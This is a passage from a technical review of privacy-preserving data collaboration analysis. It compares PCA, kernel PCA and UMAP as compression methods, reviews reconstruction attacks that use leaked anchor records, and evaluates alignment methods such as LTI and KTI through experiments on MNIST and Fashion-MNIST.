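N'konzi and Klus compared decoders on USPS, another public collection of handwritten digits, using 2,000 digits to build the map and 1,000 new ones to test it. They kept 50 components and set σ to 40. The straight-line decoder had a mean squared error of 0.0055, close to ordinary PCA's 0.0053, as the derivation for wide bandwidths suggests. Bakır and colleagues' regression lowered the error to 0.0031, about 42% below PCA's. Switching from PCA to kernel PCA gave no protection in this test. Kernel PCA does not necessarily leak more than PCA, however, since a good nonlinear decoder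 might improve on PCA's error too.

The MNIST experiment varied the kernel bandwidth and kept 100 components. It built the map from 60,000 digits and tested it on 10,000 others. An exact kernel matrix of that size would have been impractical, so the experiment approximated the kernel with 2,000 random Fourier features.

| Bandwidth σ | Error of the straight-line decoder | Error of the learned regression | Typical pixel error of the better one |
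|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 12% of the brightness range |
| 10 | 0.0076 | 0.032 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.0063 | 0.0052 | 7% |
| 40 | 0.0062 | 0.0047 | 7% |

Two MNIST digits typically lie about 10 apart, so the median heuristic would choose a bandwidth near 10 for these pixels. (Suetake and colleagues standardised their data first, which changes the distances.) The lower of the two errors was about 1.6 times as large at a bandwidth of 10 as at 40, and three times as large at 5. Even at 5, a typical pixel was off by only 12% of the brightness range.

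The row for σ = 5 also shows that a weak attack can make the data look safer than it is. Someone who tried only the learned regression would have measured an error of 0.12 and might have concluded that the narrow bandwidth hid the digits well, but the simpler decoder was almost nine times as accurate. The decoders had far more examples than the 1,000 anchors in the running example, so an attacker with only leaked anchors would probably do worse.

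### UMAP's neighbour graph

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) first builds a graph that links each record to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the records in *q* dimensions so that linked records end up close together (*UMAP*, 2018).

The party sets the number of neighbours, *n*, with a parameter named n_neighbors. For each record, UMAP finds the *n* nearest others and gives each link a weight,

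*w* = exp(−(distance − ρ) / *s*),

where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP picks a separate scale *s* for every record so that its weights add up to log₂ *n*.

For a record with four neighbours at distances 2, 3, 4 and 6, the weights must add up to log₂ 4 = 2. This requires *s* = 1.78 and gives weights of 1, 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11. Distances of 20, 30, 40 and 60 would make *s* ten times as large and leave the weights unchanged. Distances of 102, 103, 104 and 106 would also give the same weights, because UMAP subtracts ρ, the distance to the nearest neighbour. The graph therefore preserves which neighbours are closest and how their distances compare, but not the scale of those distances or how isolated the record is.

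UMAP scales distances separately for each record, so the weight *a* from one record to another can differ from the weight *b* in the opposite direction. It combines them into *a* + *b* − *ab*, so weights of 0.57 and 0.32 become 0.71. If only one of the two records is among the other's nearest neighbours, one weight is zero and the combined weight equals the other.

### The layout and the placing of new records

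UMAP gives the records starting positions, usually from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, and then moves them step by step. It turns the distance *D* between two positions into a closeness

ν = 1 / (1 + *aD*^(2*b*)),

with constants *a* and *b* that depend on the parameter min_dist. The records move so as to reduce the sum over all pairs of

−*w* log ν − (1 − *w*) log(1 − ν).

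The first term pulls linked records together, and the second pushes the others apart. The loss for a single pair is lowest when ν equals *w*. If *a* and *b* were both 1, a pair with a weight of 0.9 would ideally be 0.33 apart, and a pair with a weight of 0.1 would ideally be 3 apart. Pairs with no link have no ideal distance because the loss keeps falling as they move apart. The gap between two clusters in the layout is therefore a poor guide to the gap in the original data. To save time, UMAP samples only a few unlinked records at each step, so the final positions also depend on chance.

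The standard software places a new record by finding its nearest neighbours among the original records, starting it at a weighted average of their positions, and adjusting it while the original records stay fixed. A fitted UMAP map therefore contains the party's original records, as a kernel PCA map does. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, also cover parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to produce the layout. A party that uses this version needs only the network to compress new records.

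Both main parameters affect what the layout retains. According to *UMAP*, a small n_neighbors preserves fine structure but may break the data into separate pieces, while a large one shows the overall shape but averages out the detail. The default in umap-learn is 15 (*UMAP API Guide*). That is too many for a party with 100 digits, ten of each class, because at least five of each digit's neighbours would come from other classes. Suetake and colleagues drew an n_neighbors value between 2 and 7 for each party.

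The other parameter, min_dist, controls how tightly the records can pack together. Low values produce dense clumps, which might make it harder for an attacker to distinguish records in the same cluster. Suetake and colleagues drew min_dist at random between 0 and 0.8 for each party, so it is unclear from their results whether the parameter affects reconstruction.

### What the layout loses and what it keeps

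UMAP can produce nearly the same layout for very different datasets. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) is mainly about t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP that also arranges records by neighbourhood, but it tests UMAP too. One test used measurements from individual cells and an artificial dataset in which all points were almost equally far from each other. UMAP's layouts of the two looked much the same except for the positions of the clusters. In another test, small changes to 200 equally spaced points led to completely different layouts. An analyst who has only the layout therefore cannot work out the original distances with any confidence.

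Kernel PCA and UMAP preserve neighbourhoods, and classes too if records of the same class tend to be neighbours. A classifier mostly needs this information, which also helps an attacker. An attacker with leaked anchors can find those surrounding a private record and use their average as the reconstruction. The result would be a typical member of the neighbourhood rather than the record itself. Suetake and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their attacks on UMAP, where the learned inverse may have pulled each record towards typical examples of the nearest cluster.

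Even a typical member can reveal facts about a patient. If the ten anchors nearest to a patient all describe smokers with high blood pressure, the attacker has learned that the patient probably smokes and has high blood pressure, whatever the error in the other columns. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) found this kind of leak in image search embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar pictures close together. Attackers could infer what a picture showed from its neighbourhood, and the paper concludes that limiting reconstruction accuracy does not remove the risk. Search embeddings are built to preserve meaning, so they probably leak more of it than a 16-number UMAP layout of pixel values. But *Comprehensive review of dimensionality reduction algorithms* also warns that attackers may infer protected attributes from the reduced data that institutions exchange, without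 rebuilding any record.

The parties could choose anchors unlike their own records to weaken an attack that averages nearby anchors, but this would probably make the joint model less accurate.

### Going back from a UMAP layout

The standard UMAP software can estimate a record for any position in the layout. It takes a weighted average of the original records whose positions surround the chosen point, then adjusts that average to fit the layout. umap-learn's *Inverse transforms* warns that the function works poorly outside the area the records cover, where it often just returns one of the original records. Only someone who has the fitted map can run the function, and that person already has the records. Otherwise, returning an original record would be a serious leak for a party.

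The function also becomes impractical as *q* grows. *Compressed representation of brain genetic transcription* (2023) compared how well several methods rebuild maps of gene activity in the brain. The UMAP computation was feasible only with two components, or with four at the coarsest resolution.

A learned decoder does not have this limitation and does not need the fitted map. *Exploring Dimensionality Reduction of SDSS Spectral Abundances* (2024), a study of the chemical make-up of stars, trained a small neural network, with layers of 64 and 32 units, to predict 19 original features from two UMAP or t-SNE coordinates. An attacker could train a similar network on leaked anchors, with *q* inputs instead of two.

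### Published attacks on neighbour layouts

Few researchers have tried to rebuild records from UMAP or t-SNE layouts, and some have considered the threat remote. In *SMAP*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed an encrypted protocol that lets several parties compute a joint t-SNE layout. They protected the distances between records as carefully as the records themselves, because someone with all the distances could recover the data. But they judged it highly impractical to recover exact distances from the finished layout. That judgment is reasonable for an attacker with no examples, but it does not cover one who has leaked anchors.

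The most direct test is by Lumbut and Ponnoprat (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Leakage in Dimensionality Reduction Methods via Reconstruction Attack*. Their attacker knows every record in a dataset except one and sees the two-dimensional layout of all of them. It also knows the reduction method and has similar public records. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker adds one public image to the known records and runs the reduction method on the whole set.
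2. It repeats this for 4,000 public images, which gives 4,000 layouts, each with a known image in the unknown record's place.
3. It trains a neural network to predict the image from the layout, with the position of the target and the positions of the other records as separate inputs.
4. It applies the network to the real layout.

Lumbut and Ponnoprat attacked six methods on MNIST and chest X-rays, using 9 to 999 known records and repeating each setting five times. PCA was the easiest to attack on both datasets. Isomap, which preserves distances measured along chains of neighbours, usually came second. UMAP, t-SNE and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, resisted better, though the attack had moderate success against them on MNIST with 499 or 999 known records. Sparse random projection, whose random matrix is mostly zeros, was the hardest to attack.

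They attribute the difference to randomness. PCA and Isomap give the same result every time, while the other four start from random values and produce a new layout on each run, so the network could not find a stable pattern. They recommend randomised methods for publishing layouts of sensitive data.

That advice does not apply to data collaboration analysis. Even if the map was initialized randomly, it is fixed by the time the party uploads anything, so an attacker with leaked anchors does not need to rerun the method.

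Random projection shows the difference most clearly. It is a linear map, so an attacker with all the anchors can calculate its matrix, as with PCA. It did well in the test largely because it kept almost no information from the images. Under the paper's formula, each column of the matrix has one non-zero entry on average, so each of the two uploaded numbers is often a rescaled copy of a single pixel, and about 37% of columns contain only zeros.

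The errors are also hard to interpret because Lumbut and Ponnoprat do not report the error of an attacker who ignores the layout. On the digits, the attack's errors were roughly 0.04 to 0.10 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, always guessing the average MNIST digit gives an error of about 0.067. An error of 0.10 would then be worse than that guess, and an error of 0.04 would still be 60% of the guess's error. The test used only two numbers per record, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker could rebuild from 16.

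*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) trained a classifier to infer facts about a machine-learning model from a published t-SNE plot of its internal data. The attack did not try to rebuild any record. Adding noise to the coordinates reduced the attack's accuracy at first, but accuracy returned to about the level reached on unprotected plots once the attacker also trained on noisy ones.

### No proven minimum error

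A nonlinear map prevents an attacker from recovering every record with one matrix, but it may still keep all the information. Suppose a party uploads the cube of a blood value, so that 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 8 and 27. A linear attack using the best-fitting straight line estimates the original values as 1.21, 1.71 and 3.08, but taking the cube root recovers all three exactly.

Kernel PCA and UMAP are much harder to reverse than a cube, but no theorem gives a minimum error for an attacker against either method as parties would normally use it. The artificial dataset that imitated the cell measurements suggests that UMAP discards a great deal, but that result concerns whole datasets with no known points. An attacker with leaked anchors has a narrower problem, because the anchors fix the layout and the attacker only has to work out which records the map would place at one particular point among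 them.

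## Aligning the parties' representations

The warping in a nonlinear map makes it hard for an attacker to reverse, but also hard for the analyst to align with the other parties' maps. PCA maps need aligning too, because each party fits its own. The alignment method can matter as much as the reduction. With ten parties, 1,000 digits in total and PCA at *q* = 16, Suetake and colleagues measured a joint accuracy of 51.7%, 75.5% or 82.4%, depending only on the alignment method.

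### The all-zero solution

Let *B*ᵢ be party *i*'s compressed anchors, a table with one row per anchor and *q* columns. The analyst looks for matrices *G*ᵢ that turn every party's table into the same table, *Z*, known as the target. The obvious approach is to minimise the total squared difference,

Σᵢ ‖*B*ᵢ*G*ᵢ − *Z*‖²,

over all the matrices *G*ᵢ and *Z*.

Suppose two parties each reduce a record to one number. Party 1 sends the compressed anchors 1, 2 and 3, and party 2 sends 2, 4 and 7. Multiplying party 2's numbers by 0.5 gives 1, 2 and 3.5, which differ from party 1's only by 0.5 in the last row. Halving both columns then cuts the squared difference to a quarter, and multiplying both by zero removes it. Setting every *G*ᵢ and *Z* to zero therefore minimizes the difference, but it also turns every private record into zeros and leaves the classifier nothing to learn from. Each alignment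 method adds a rule that excludes this solution.

### Choosing the target first

The oldest of these methods, the minimum perturbation method, fixes *Z* before calculating the alignment maps. The analyst places the parties' tables side by side, which for ten parties with *q* = 16 gives a matrix with 160 columns. The analyst then calculates the matrix's *q* leading left singular vectors, the unit-length columns that together account for as much of the tables' contents as possible. These vectors form the columns of *U*, and the target is *Z* = *UR*, where *R* can be any invertible matrix. Ordinary least squares then gives *G*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ†*Z*.

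Imakura and colleagues proved in 2021 that with this alignment, the joint model makes the same predictions as a model trained centrally on everyone's records after a single common reduction, *F*₁*G*₁, if two conditions hold. The parties' linear maps must have the same range, meaning their columns span the same space, and the compressed anchors must have rank *q*.

To see why, note that if the ranges are the same, each map is *F*ᵢ = *F*₁*E*ᵢ for some invertible matrix *E*ᵢ. Party *i*'s compressed anchors are then *B*ᵢ = *B*₁*E*ᵢ. If *G*₁ takes party 1's anchors to the target, *E*ᵢ⁻¹*G*₁ takes party *i*'s there, and

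*F*ᵢ*E*ᵢ⁻¹*G*₁ = *F*₁*G*₁.

So the parties can use different secret maps and still get identical representations. The theorem compares the joint model with central analysis of the reduced data, so anything the reduction discards is still lost.

Imakura and colleagues ran a test with four parties holding 50 digit images each and an anchor dataset of 2,000 rows of random numbers. They ran PCA on all the training images, kept 25 directions, and multiplied them by a different random matrix for each party. In ten runs, the joint model's predictions matched the central model's exactly.

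They then added random errors to the parties' maps in 500 further runs, with errors from negligible to roughly a quarter of the map's own size. The more the maps' ranges differed, the more the two models' predictions disagreed. The analyst can use the compressed anchors alone to estimate how much the ranges differ, by computing τ, the ratio of the size of the singular values after the first *q* to the size of the first *q*. If all parties kept the same directions, τ is zero. Disagreement, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions, stayed roughly below 1.65√τ. A τ of 0.0001 would allow a disagreement of about 0.016, and a τ of 0.01 about 0.16. The analyst can check τ before training with little computation, although the rule comes from one experiment with purely random errors.

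### PCA maps from different small datasets

The parties could not have made the maps in that experiment, because running PCA on all the digits requires pooling them. When each party fits PCA to its own records, the maps have different ranges.

Suppose each record has two features, *u* and *v*, and each party keeps one number. Party 1's records vary mostly in *u*, so it keeps *u*. Party 2 keeps 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*. The record (0, 1) becomes 0 at party 1 and 0.8 at party 2. The analyst can multiply party 1's column by any number and the 0 stays 0, so alignment can't restore a direction that a party has dropped.

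On handwritten digits, accuracy falls little when each party fits its own map. When each of ten parties fitted PCA to its own 100 digits, the accuracy of Imakura and colleagues' joint model was within one percentage point of that achieved with the pooled original data. This is probably because digits from different samples vary in much the same leading directions. In their paper on orthonormal bases, Nosaka and colleagues compared maps that share a range with maps that the parties generated independently. Using their own alignment method and a neural network classifier, they measured an accuracy on MNIST of 95.9% with a shared range and 95.3% without.

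The loss was much larger when the parties' data differed more. In one test, four parties held molecules described by 2,048 features, and each party had molecules of only one class. The score was ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. On the AMES dataset, it fell from 88.6% with a shared range to 67.9% with independent maps, and on the other five molecule datasets it fell by 13 to 23 points. Nosaka and colleagues conclude that a shared range is helpful but not critical, which fits their digit results but not their molecule results.

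Parties could get a shared range by running PCA on public data and then each multiplying the result by its own secret matrix. But the directions found in public data may fit the private data poorly. When Nosaka and colleagues predicted how long patients stay in 50 hospitals, maps with a shared range did no better than independent ones. The typical error was 4.08 days with a shared range and 4.07 with independent maps, compared with 4.17 when a hospital used only its own data and 4.00 with pooled data. With a shared range, every party can also see which directions the others kept.

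### Restricting the maps to rotations

The 2021 theorem holds for every invertible *R*, but the accuracy of the trained classifier depends on which one the analyst picks. If *R* multiplies one column by 1,000, the distances between records depend almost entirely on that column, and a distance-based classifier makes little use of the others. Nosaka and colleagues tested the effect of *R* with 100 parties holding 100 images each and *q* = 100. A support vector machine classified 94.5% of MNIST digits correctly with *R* set to the identity matrix and 90.5% with a random *R*. The neural network's accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. Analysts normally use the identity matrix, which Nosaka and colleagues consider a sensible habit without a theoretical justification.

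The method is also sensitive to scale. A party whose compressed values are ten times larger than everyone else's has far more influence on the singular vectors, and therefore on the target.

Nosaka and colleagues' own method, orthogonal alignment, allows each *G*ᵢ only to rotate or reflect the data. This rules out the all-zero solution, because a rotation preserves lengths. The target is one party's table, such as *B*₁. In the squared difference ‖*B*ᵢ*G*ᵢ − *B*₁‖², only the term −2 Tr(*G*ᵢᵀ*B*ᵢᵀ*B*₁) depends on *G*ᵢ. A singular value decomposition gives the best rotation directly:

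*B*ᵢᵀ*B*₁ = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, so *G*ᵢ = *UV*ᵀ.

Suppose party 1 compresses two anchors to (3, 0) and (0, 1), and party 2 compresses the same anchors to (0, 3) and (−1, 0). Then *B*₂ᵀ*B*₁ has rows (0, −1) and (9, 0), and its singular values are 9 and 1. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which turns party 2's anchors exactly into party 1's.

With 50 parties, *q* = 50 and 20,000 anchors, the calculation took 1.6 seconds, compared with 171 seconds for the minimum perturbation method. Rotating the target at random changed accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every test.

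Aligning the representations with a rotation works well only if the parties' maps have perpendicular columns of unit length. PCA produces such maps, and a party can safely mix their columns with a secret rotation. If it mixes them with an arbitrary invertible matrix, the matrix can stretch the data in ways a rotation can't undo. With such mixing, even when the maps shared a range, the support vector machine's accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.6% to 88.8%, and the score on AMES fell from 88.6% to 59.9%. The minimum perturbation method was hardly affected.

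### Constraining the target instead

Kawakami, Takano and Imakura proposed a method that needs no target. The analyst minimises the differences between every pair of parties,

ΣᵢΣⱼ ‖*B*ᵢ*G*ᵢ − *B*ⱼ*G*ⱼ‖²,

while fixing the total squared length of each aligned column, added up over all parties, at 1. The solution comes from a generalised eigenvalue problem, an eigenvalue problem with a second matrix on the right-hand side. Suetake and colleagues object that the constraint treats each column separately, so it does not by itself stop two columns from carrying the same information. The method also relies on rank conditions, and its inventors gave no explicit proof that the result is the best possible.

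Suetake and colleagues' alternative, linear target-normalised integration (LTI), returns to the original least-squares problem and requires the columns of the target to be perpendicular and of length 1, or *Z*ᵀ*Z* = *I*. For any given target, the best alignment map is again *B*ᵢ†*Z*. What remains is the part of the target that party *i* cannot reproduce from its own columns. If *P*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ*B*ᵢ† is the matrix that projects onto those columns, *M* is the sum of all the *P*ᵢ, and there are *c* parties, the total squared difference is

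*cq* − Tr(*Z*ᵀ*MZ*).

This is smallest when the columns of *Z* are the *q* eigenvectors of *M* with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the sum, over the parties, of the share of its column's squared length that each party can reproduce. With ten parties, an eigenvalue of 10 means they can all reproduce the column perfectly.

In the example with *u* and 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*, let the anchors be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Party 1 sends 1 and 0, and party 2 sends 0.6 and 0.8. The largest eigenvalue of *M* is 1.6 out of a possible 2. The target is (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between the two parties' columns, and each party can reproduce 80% of it.

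LTI has neither weakness of the minimum perturbation method. Its target is determined up to a rotation, and a party's scale has no effect because rescaling *B*ᵢ leaves *P*ᵢ unchanged. However, LTI is not much more accurate than the eigenvalue method. When the compressed anchors have full column rank, both methods find eigenvectors of the same matrix *M* and differ only in how much they stretch each column. This stretching doesn't affect a random forest, which uses only the order of the values in a column. In Suetake and colleagues' regression tests, which used random forests, the errors of the two methods never differed by more than 0.08. LTI's main advantages are its proof and its weaker assumptions.

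### Why a matrix cannot align UMAP layouts

Suppose two parties use UMAP to reduce each digit to one number. In Party 1's layout, the 3s are around 0, the 5s around 5 and the 8s around 10. In Party 2's layout, the 5s are around 0, the 3s around 5 and the 8s around 10. Both layouts are good because each keeps similar digits together. But a matrix can only stretch or shift a single column, so it cannot swap the first two groups and leave the third in place. With more columns a matrix can do more, but it still applies the same transformation to every region of the layout.

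According to Suetake and colleagues, the published version of Mashiko and colleagues' 2025 bookkeeping study found that the joint analysis was less accurate with nonlinear reduction than with linear reduction. Suetake and colleagues suspect that the linear alignment caused this. They give no numbers, and a preprint of the study from August 2025 covers only PCA.

Their remedy is kernel-based target-normalised integration (KTI), which replaces each matrix *G*ᵢ with a flexible function *g*ᵢ. The analyst minimises

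Σᵢ (‖*g*ᵢ(*B*ᵢ) − *Z*‖² + λ‖*g*ᵢ‖²), with *Z*ᵀ*Z* = *I*.

The second term penalises functions that bend sharply. Without it, the functions could map the anchors perfectly onto nearly any target, and we could infer nothing about the private records from agreement on the anchors.

For a given target, the solution is kernel ridge regression:

*g*ᵢ(*x*) = *k*ᵢ(*x*)(*K*ᵢ + λ*I*)⁻¹*Z*.

Here *k*ᵢ(*x*) lists the similarity of a compressed record *x* to each of party *i*'s compressed anchors, and *K*ᵢ holds the similarities among those anchors. A record's aligned position is a weighted combination of the anchors' target positions, with weights that depend on which anchors the record resembles. In the UMAP example, a record at 5 in party 2's layout resembles the anchor 3s there, so it ends up near the target position of the 3s.

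The best target again comes from an eigenvalue problem and consists of the eigenvectors with the *q* smallest eigenvalues of λΣᵢ(*K*ᵢ + λ*I*)⁻¹. Building the maps takes more computation, which grows with the cube of the number of anchors, so doubling the anchors makes the work eight times as large. Applying a finished map also takes longer, because it compares each record with every anchor.

### Using the anchors' classes

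KTI makes the parties agree but does nothing to keep the classes apart. Suetake and colleagues therefore added a penalty that they call the target-similarity Laplacian (TSL). For each party, the analyst links every anchor to those of its ten nearest neighbours that have the same label. It then averages the links over the parties. If two anchor 7s are mutual neighbours in six of ten layouts, their link has a weight *w* of 0.6. The penalty is half the sum of

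*w*ₐ_b ‖*Z*ₐ − *Z*_b‖²

over all pairs of anchors *a* and *b*, where *Z*ₐ is the target position of anchor *a*. Moving linked anchors closer together reduces it, so the target groups anchors by class.

A further constraint requires each column of the target to sum to zero. Without it, a column could contain the same value for every anchor. All parties can easily agree on such a column, and it satisfies the length constraint, but it helps a classifier no more than a column of zeros.

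TSL requires the analyst to know the class labels of all the anchors, so an attacker on the analyst's side knows them too.

### Alignment under UMAP with 2 to 64 parties

In their main comparison, from May 2026, Suetake and colleagues used UMAP to reduce each image to ten numbers and varied the number of parties from 2 to 64. Each party held 100 images, so every new party added data, and they repeated each setting 100 times. To make the parties' maps differ, they had some parties measure the distance between images by correlation, others by the cosine of the angle between them, and others by straight-line distance.

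KTI was generally more accurate than the linear methods on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and its lead tended to grow with the number of parties. LTI and the eigenvalue method were usually the next most accurate, ahead of the minimum perturbation method and orthogonal alignment. The linear methods were often less accurate than a single party's training alone. Adding TSL to KTI consistently improved accuracy, and adding the centring constraint as well tended to give the best results. A version of the penalty that linked neighbours regardless of class did not help as much.

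Good alignment did not make up for the information UMAP had discarded. With ten parties and *q* = 16, KTI with TSL reached 59.4% accuracy on MNIST, while a random forest trained on only 200 pooled original images reached 68.0%.

### Matching the alignment to the reduction

KTI's advantage disappears when the parties use PCA. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten parties, 1,000 real images as anchors and *q* = 16.

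| Images and reduction | LTI | KTI | KTI with TSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PCA | 75.5 | 51.7 | 82.4 |
| MNIST, UMAP | 51.2 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PCA | 72.1 | 63.1 | 70.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, UMAP | 54.4 | 59.8 | 60.7 |

The paper's regression tests show the same pattern more strongly. One task was to predict where along the body a CT slice was taken, and the other was to predict the latitude of a position inside a building. The figures are typical errors, so lower is better.

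| Task and reduction | Party alone | Pooled data | LTI | KTI | KTI with TSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices, PCA | 13.02 | 6.41 | 8.91 | 14.62 | 11.75 |
| CT slices, UMAP | 13.02 | 6.41 | 12.90 | 12.18 | 12.10 |
| Indoor latitude, PCA | 28.54 | 13.43 | 18.04 | 27.93 | 24.47 |
| Indoor latitude, UMAP | 28.54 | 13.43 | 26.53 | 23.20 | 22.95 |

With PCA and linear alignment, the collaboration closed 62% of the gap between local training and pooling on the CT slices and 69% on the indoor positions. All four linear methods performed almost equally well on the CT slices, with errors between 8.91 and 8.96. KTI did worse on the CT slices than a party working alone.

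KTI's weakness under PCA may be partly due to its settings. Suetake and colleagues used the kernel exp(−distance²) in every test without tuning it. Its value falls to 0.02 at a distance of 2, and two PCA-compressed digits often lie much further apart. Almost all records would then have a similarity near zero to almost all anchors. A wider kernel might narrow the gap, but a matrix is still the natural choice for PCA maps.

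Some of the accuracy gain from TSL may come from the labelled anchors and not from the collaboration. In the accuracy table, the anchors were 1,000 real labelled images, as many as the parties' private images put together. An analyst could train a classifier on one party's compressed anchors and their labels without using any private record, but Suetake and colleagues do not report how accurate that would be. Parties considering TSL should measure that baseline before uploading private data.

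### Anchors that help the analyst and the attacker

In most of their tests, Suetake and colleagues made the anchors with SMOTE, a method that creates a new record between a real record and one of its near neighbours of the same class. From the records (40, 30) and (50, 34), for example, it might create (43, 31.2), which is 30% of the way from the first to the second. This let them vary the number of anchors separately from the number of real images used to make them. They ran 30 trials per setting.

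Raising the number of anchors from 100 to 1,600, all made from 100 source images, improved accuracy overall. Raising the number of source images from 10 to 1,000, with the number of anchors fixed at 1,000, improved it more. KTI benefited most in both cases.

This is probably because two linear maps agree on every possible record if they agree on anchors that span all directions, whereas two flexible functions that agree on the anchors may still differ wherever no anchors are nearby. KTI therefore needs anchors everywhere private records lie, and more variations on the same few images don't provide them.

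Diverse, realistic anchors reduce privacy even if nothing leaks. Suetake and colleagues included the real source images in the anchor dataset. If collaborating hospitals did the same, each would receive the original source records, which would have to be public or come from patients who had agreed to share them.

If the anchors leak to the analyst, realistic anchors also help an attacker. A SMOTE anchor is a weighted average of two source images, so 1,000 anchors made from 100 sources span at most 100 dimensions of the 784-dimensional pixel space. An attacker who has all the anchors can recover a party's linear map only within that subspace. This limit largely disappears with 1,000 different source images. Random anchors offer no protection either, because 1,000 random rows span all 784 dimensions.

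The conflict between accuracy and privacy is harder to avoid for nonlinear maps. Random images reveal little about where UMAP places real digits, so they are of little use to either an attacker or the analyst who has to align the layouts. Realistic anchors reveal where real records go, so unless the parties add noise to the compressed anchors, each anchor that improves the alignment also helps an attacker if it leaks.

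## PCA, kernel PCA and UMAP compared

Suetake and colleagues tested PCA, kernel PCA and UMAP in the same collaboration and against the same attacks, measuring accuracy and reconstruction at three values of *q*. A larger *q* usually raised both scores with PCA and kernel PCA, while both stayed fairly low with UMAP. The attacks were weak, and the results don't show whether a party that uses UMAP gains anything over training alone.

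### How the experiment worked

Ten parties held 100 images each, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each party reduced its images to 4, 16 or 64 numbers with one of the three methods. The parties also compressed 1,000 real images as anchors, 100 from each class. After alignment, a random forest classified 1,000 new images. Suetake and colleagues ran every combination 30 times with different random splits of the data.

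For the attack, they assumed that the analyst had obtained the originals of 300 anchors from only three classes. For MNIST these were the digits 0, 1 and 2, and for Fashion-MNIST they were T-shirts, trousers and pullovers. The analyst already had the compressed versions, so it had 300 input-output pairs for the target party's map. It tried three ways to learn how to reverse the map:

- Linear regression predicts the original pixels directly from the compressed numbers.
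- The pseudoinverse attack estimates the matrix that turns pixels into compressed numbers, reverses it as far as possible, and fills in the rest with an average image.
- A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units learns a nonlinear reversal.

The attacker then rebuilt 350 images, 50 from each of the other seven classes. Suetake and colleagues reported the highest label-match rate (the share of rebuilt images that a separate forest labelled correctly) among the three attacks.

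### Both scores for all 18 settings

All scores in the table are percentages. The table has two accuracy columns because the best alignment method depends on the reduction method. LTI aligns the parties' data with matrices, while KTI with TSL uses flexible functions and the anchors' class labels. KTI without TSL was never the most accurate of the three.

| Images | *q* | Method | Accuracy with LTI | Accuracy with KTI and TSL | Label-match rate | Best attack |
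|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | PCA | 40.8 | 39.4 | 26.7 | Pseudoinverse |
| MNIST | 4 | Kernel PCA | 34.6 | 32.9 | 18.8 | Linear regression |
| MNIST | 4 | UMAP | 34.9 | 45.7 | 14.3 | Pseudoinverse |
| MNIST | 16 | PCA | 75.5 | 82.4 | 63.2 | Pseudoinverse |
| MNIST | 16 | Kernel PCA | 63.6 | 68.5 | 54.0 | Linear regression |
| MNIST | 16 | UMAP | 51.2 | 59.4 | 15.9 | Linear regression |
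| MNIST | 64 | PCA | 75.1 | 85.9 | 83.4 | Pseudoinverse |
| MNIST | 64 | Kernel PCA | 63.5 | 75.3 | 68.4 | Linear regression |
| MNIST | 64 | UMAP | 55.4 | 59.8 | 15.3 | Linear regression |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | PCA | 53.8 | 57.3 | 21.1 | Pseudoinverse |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | Kernel PCA | 47.6 | 48.9 | 14.2 | Linear regression |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | UMAP | 41.6 | 52.7 | 15.1 | Neural network |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | PCA | 72.1 | 70.9 | 55.7 | Pseudoinverse |
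| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | Kernel PCA | 66.4 | 68.4 | 32.6 | Linear regression |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | UMAP | 54.4 | 60.7 | 22.0 | Linear regression |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64 | PCA | 72.5 | 72.0 | 68.7 | Pseudoinverse |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64 | Kernel PCA | 65.6 | 71.7 | 45.4 | Linear regression |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64 | UMAP | 57.5 | 61.7 | 18.9 | Linear regression |

The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±1.4 points for accuracy and ±3.3 points for label-match rates, so differences of a point or less mean little.

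Always naming one class would give a label-match rate of 14.3%, or one in seven. The confidence interval includes this value in five of the 18 settings, four with UMAP and one with kernel PCA at *q* = 4 on Fashion-MNIST. In these settings the attacks recovered no measurable information about the class. UMAP's rates on Fashion-MNIST at *q* = 16 and 64 are slightly but clearly higher, so the attacks did recover some class information there.

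### What extra accuracy costs

The next table compares the settings by their exchange rate, which is how many points the label-match rate rises for each point of accuracy gained. Accuracy is measured with KTI and TSL throughout.

| Images and method | *q* from 4 to 16: accuracy | Label match | Exchange rate | *q* from 16 to 64: accuracy | Label match | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
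| MNIST, PCA | +43.0 | +36.5 | 0.8 | +3.5 | +20.2 | 5.8 |
| MNIST, kernel PCA | +35.6 | +35.2 | 1.0 | +6.8 | +14.4 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, UMAP | +13.7 | +1.6 | 0.1 | +0.4 | −0.6 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, PCA | +13.6 | +34.6 | 2.5 | +1.1 | +13.0 | 11.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, kernel PCA | +19.5 | +18.4 | 0.9 | +3.3 | +12.8 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, UMAP | +8.0 | +6.9 | 0.9 | +1.0 | −3.1 | – |

Going from 4 to 16 numbers raises accuracy at least as much as it raises the label-match rate in every row except PCA on Fashion-MNIST. PCA's trade-off between accuracy and reconstruction risk is much worse when going from 16 to 64. On MNIST, the extra 48 numbers let the forest classify 35 more of the 1,000 test digits correctly, but they also make about 71 more of the 350 rebuilt digits recognisable.

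The rate of 11.8 for PCA on Fashion-MNIST is imprecise because the gain in accuracy is small. It could be anywhere from about 7 to 40, given the confidence intervals of the two accuracy figures. The MNIST rate is more precise, at roughly 5 to 7.

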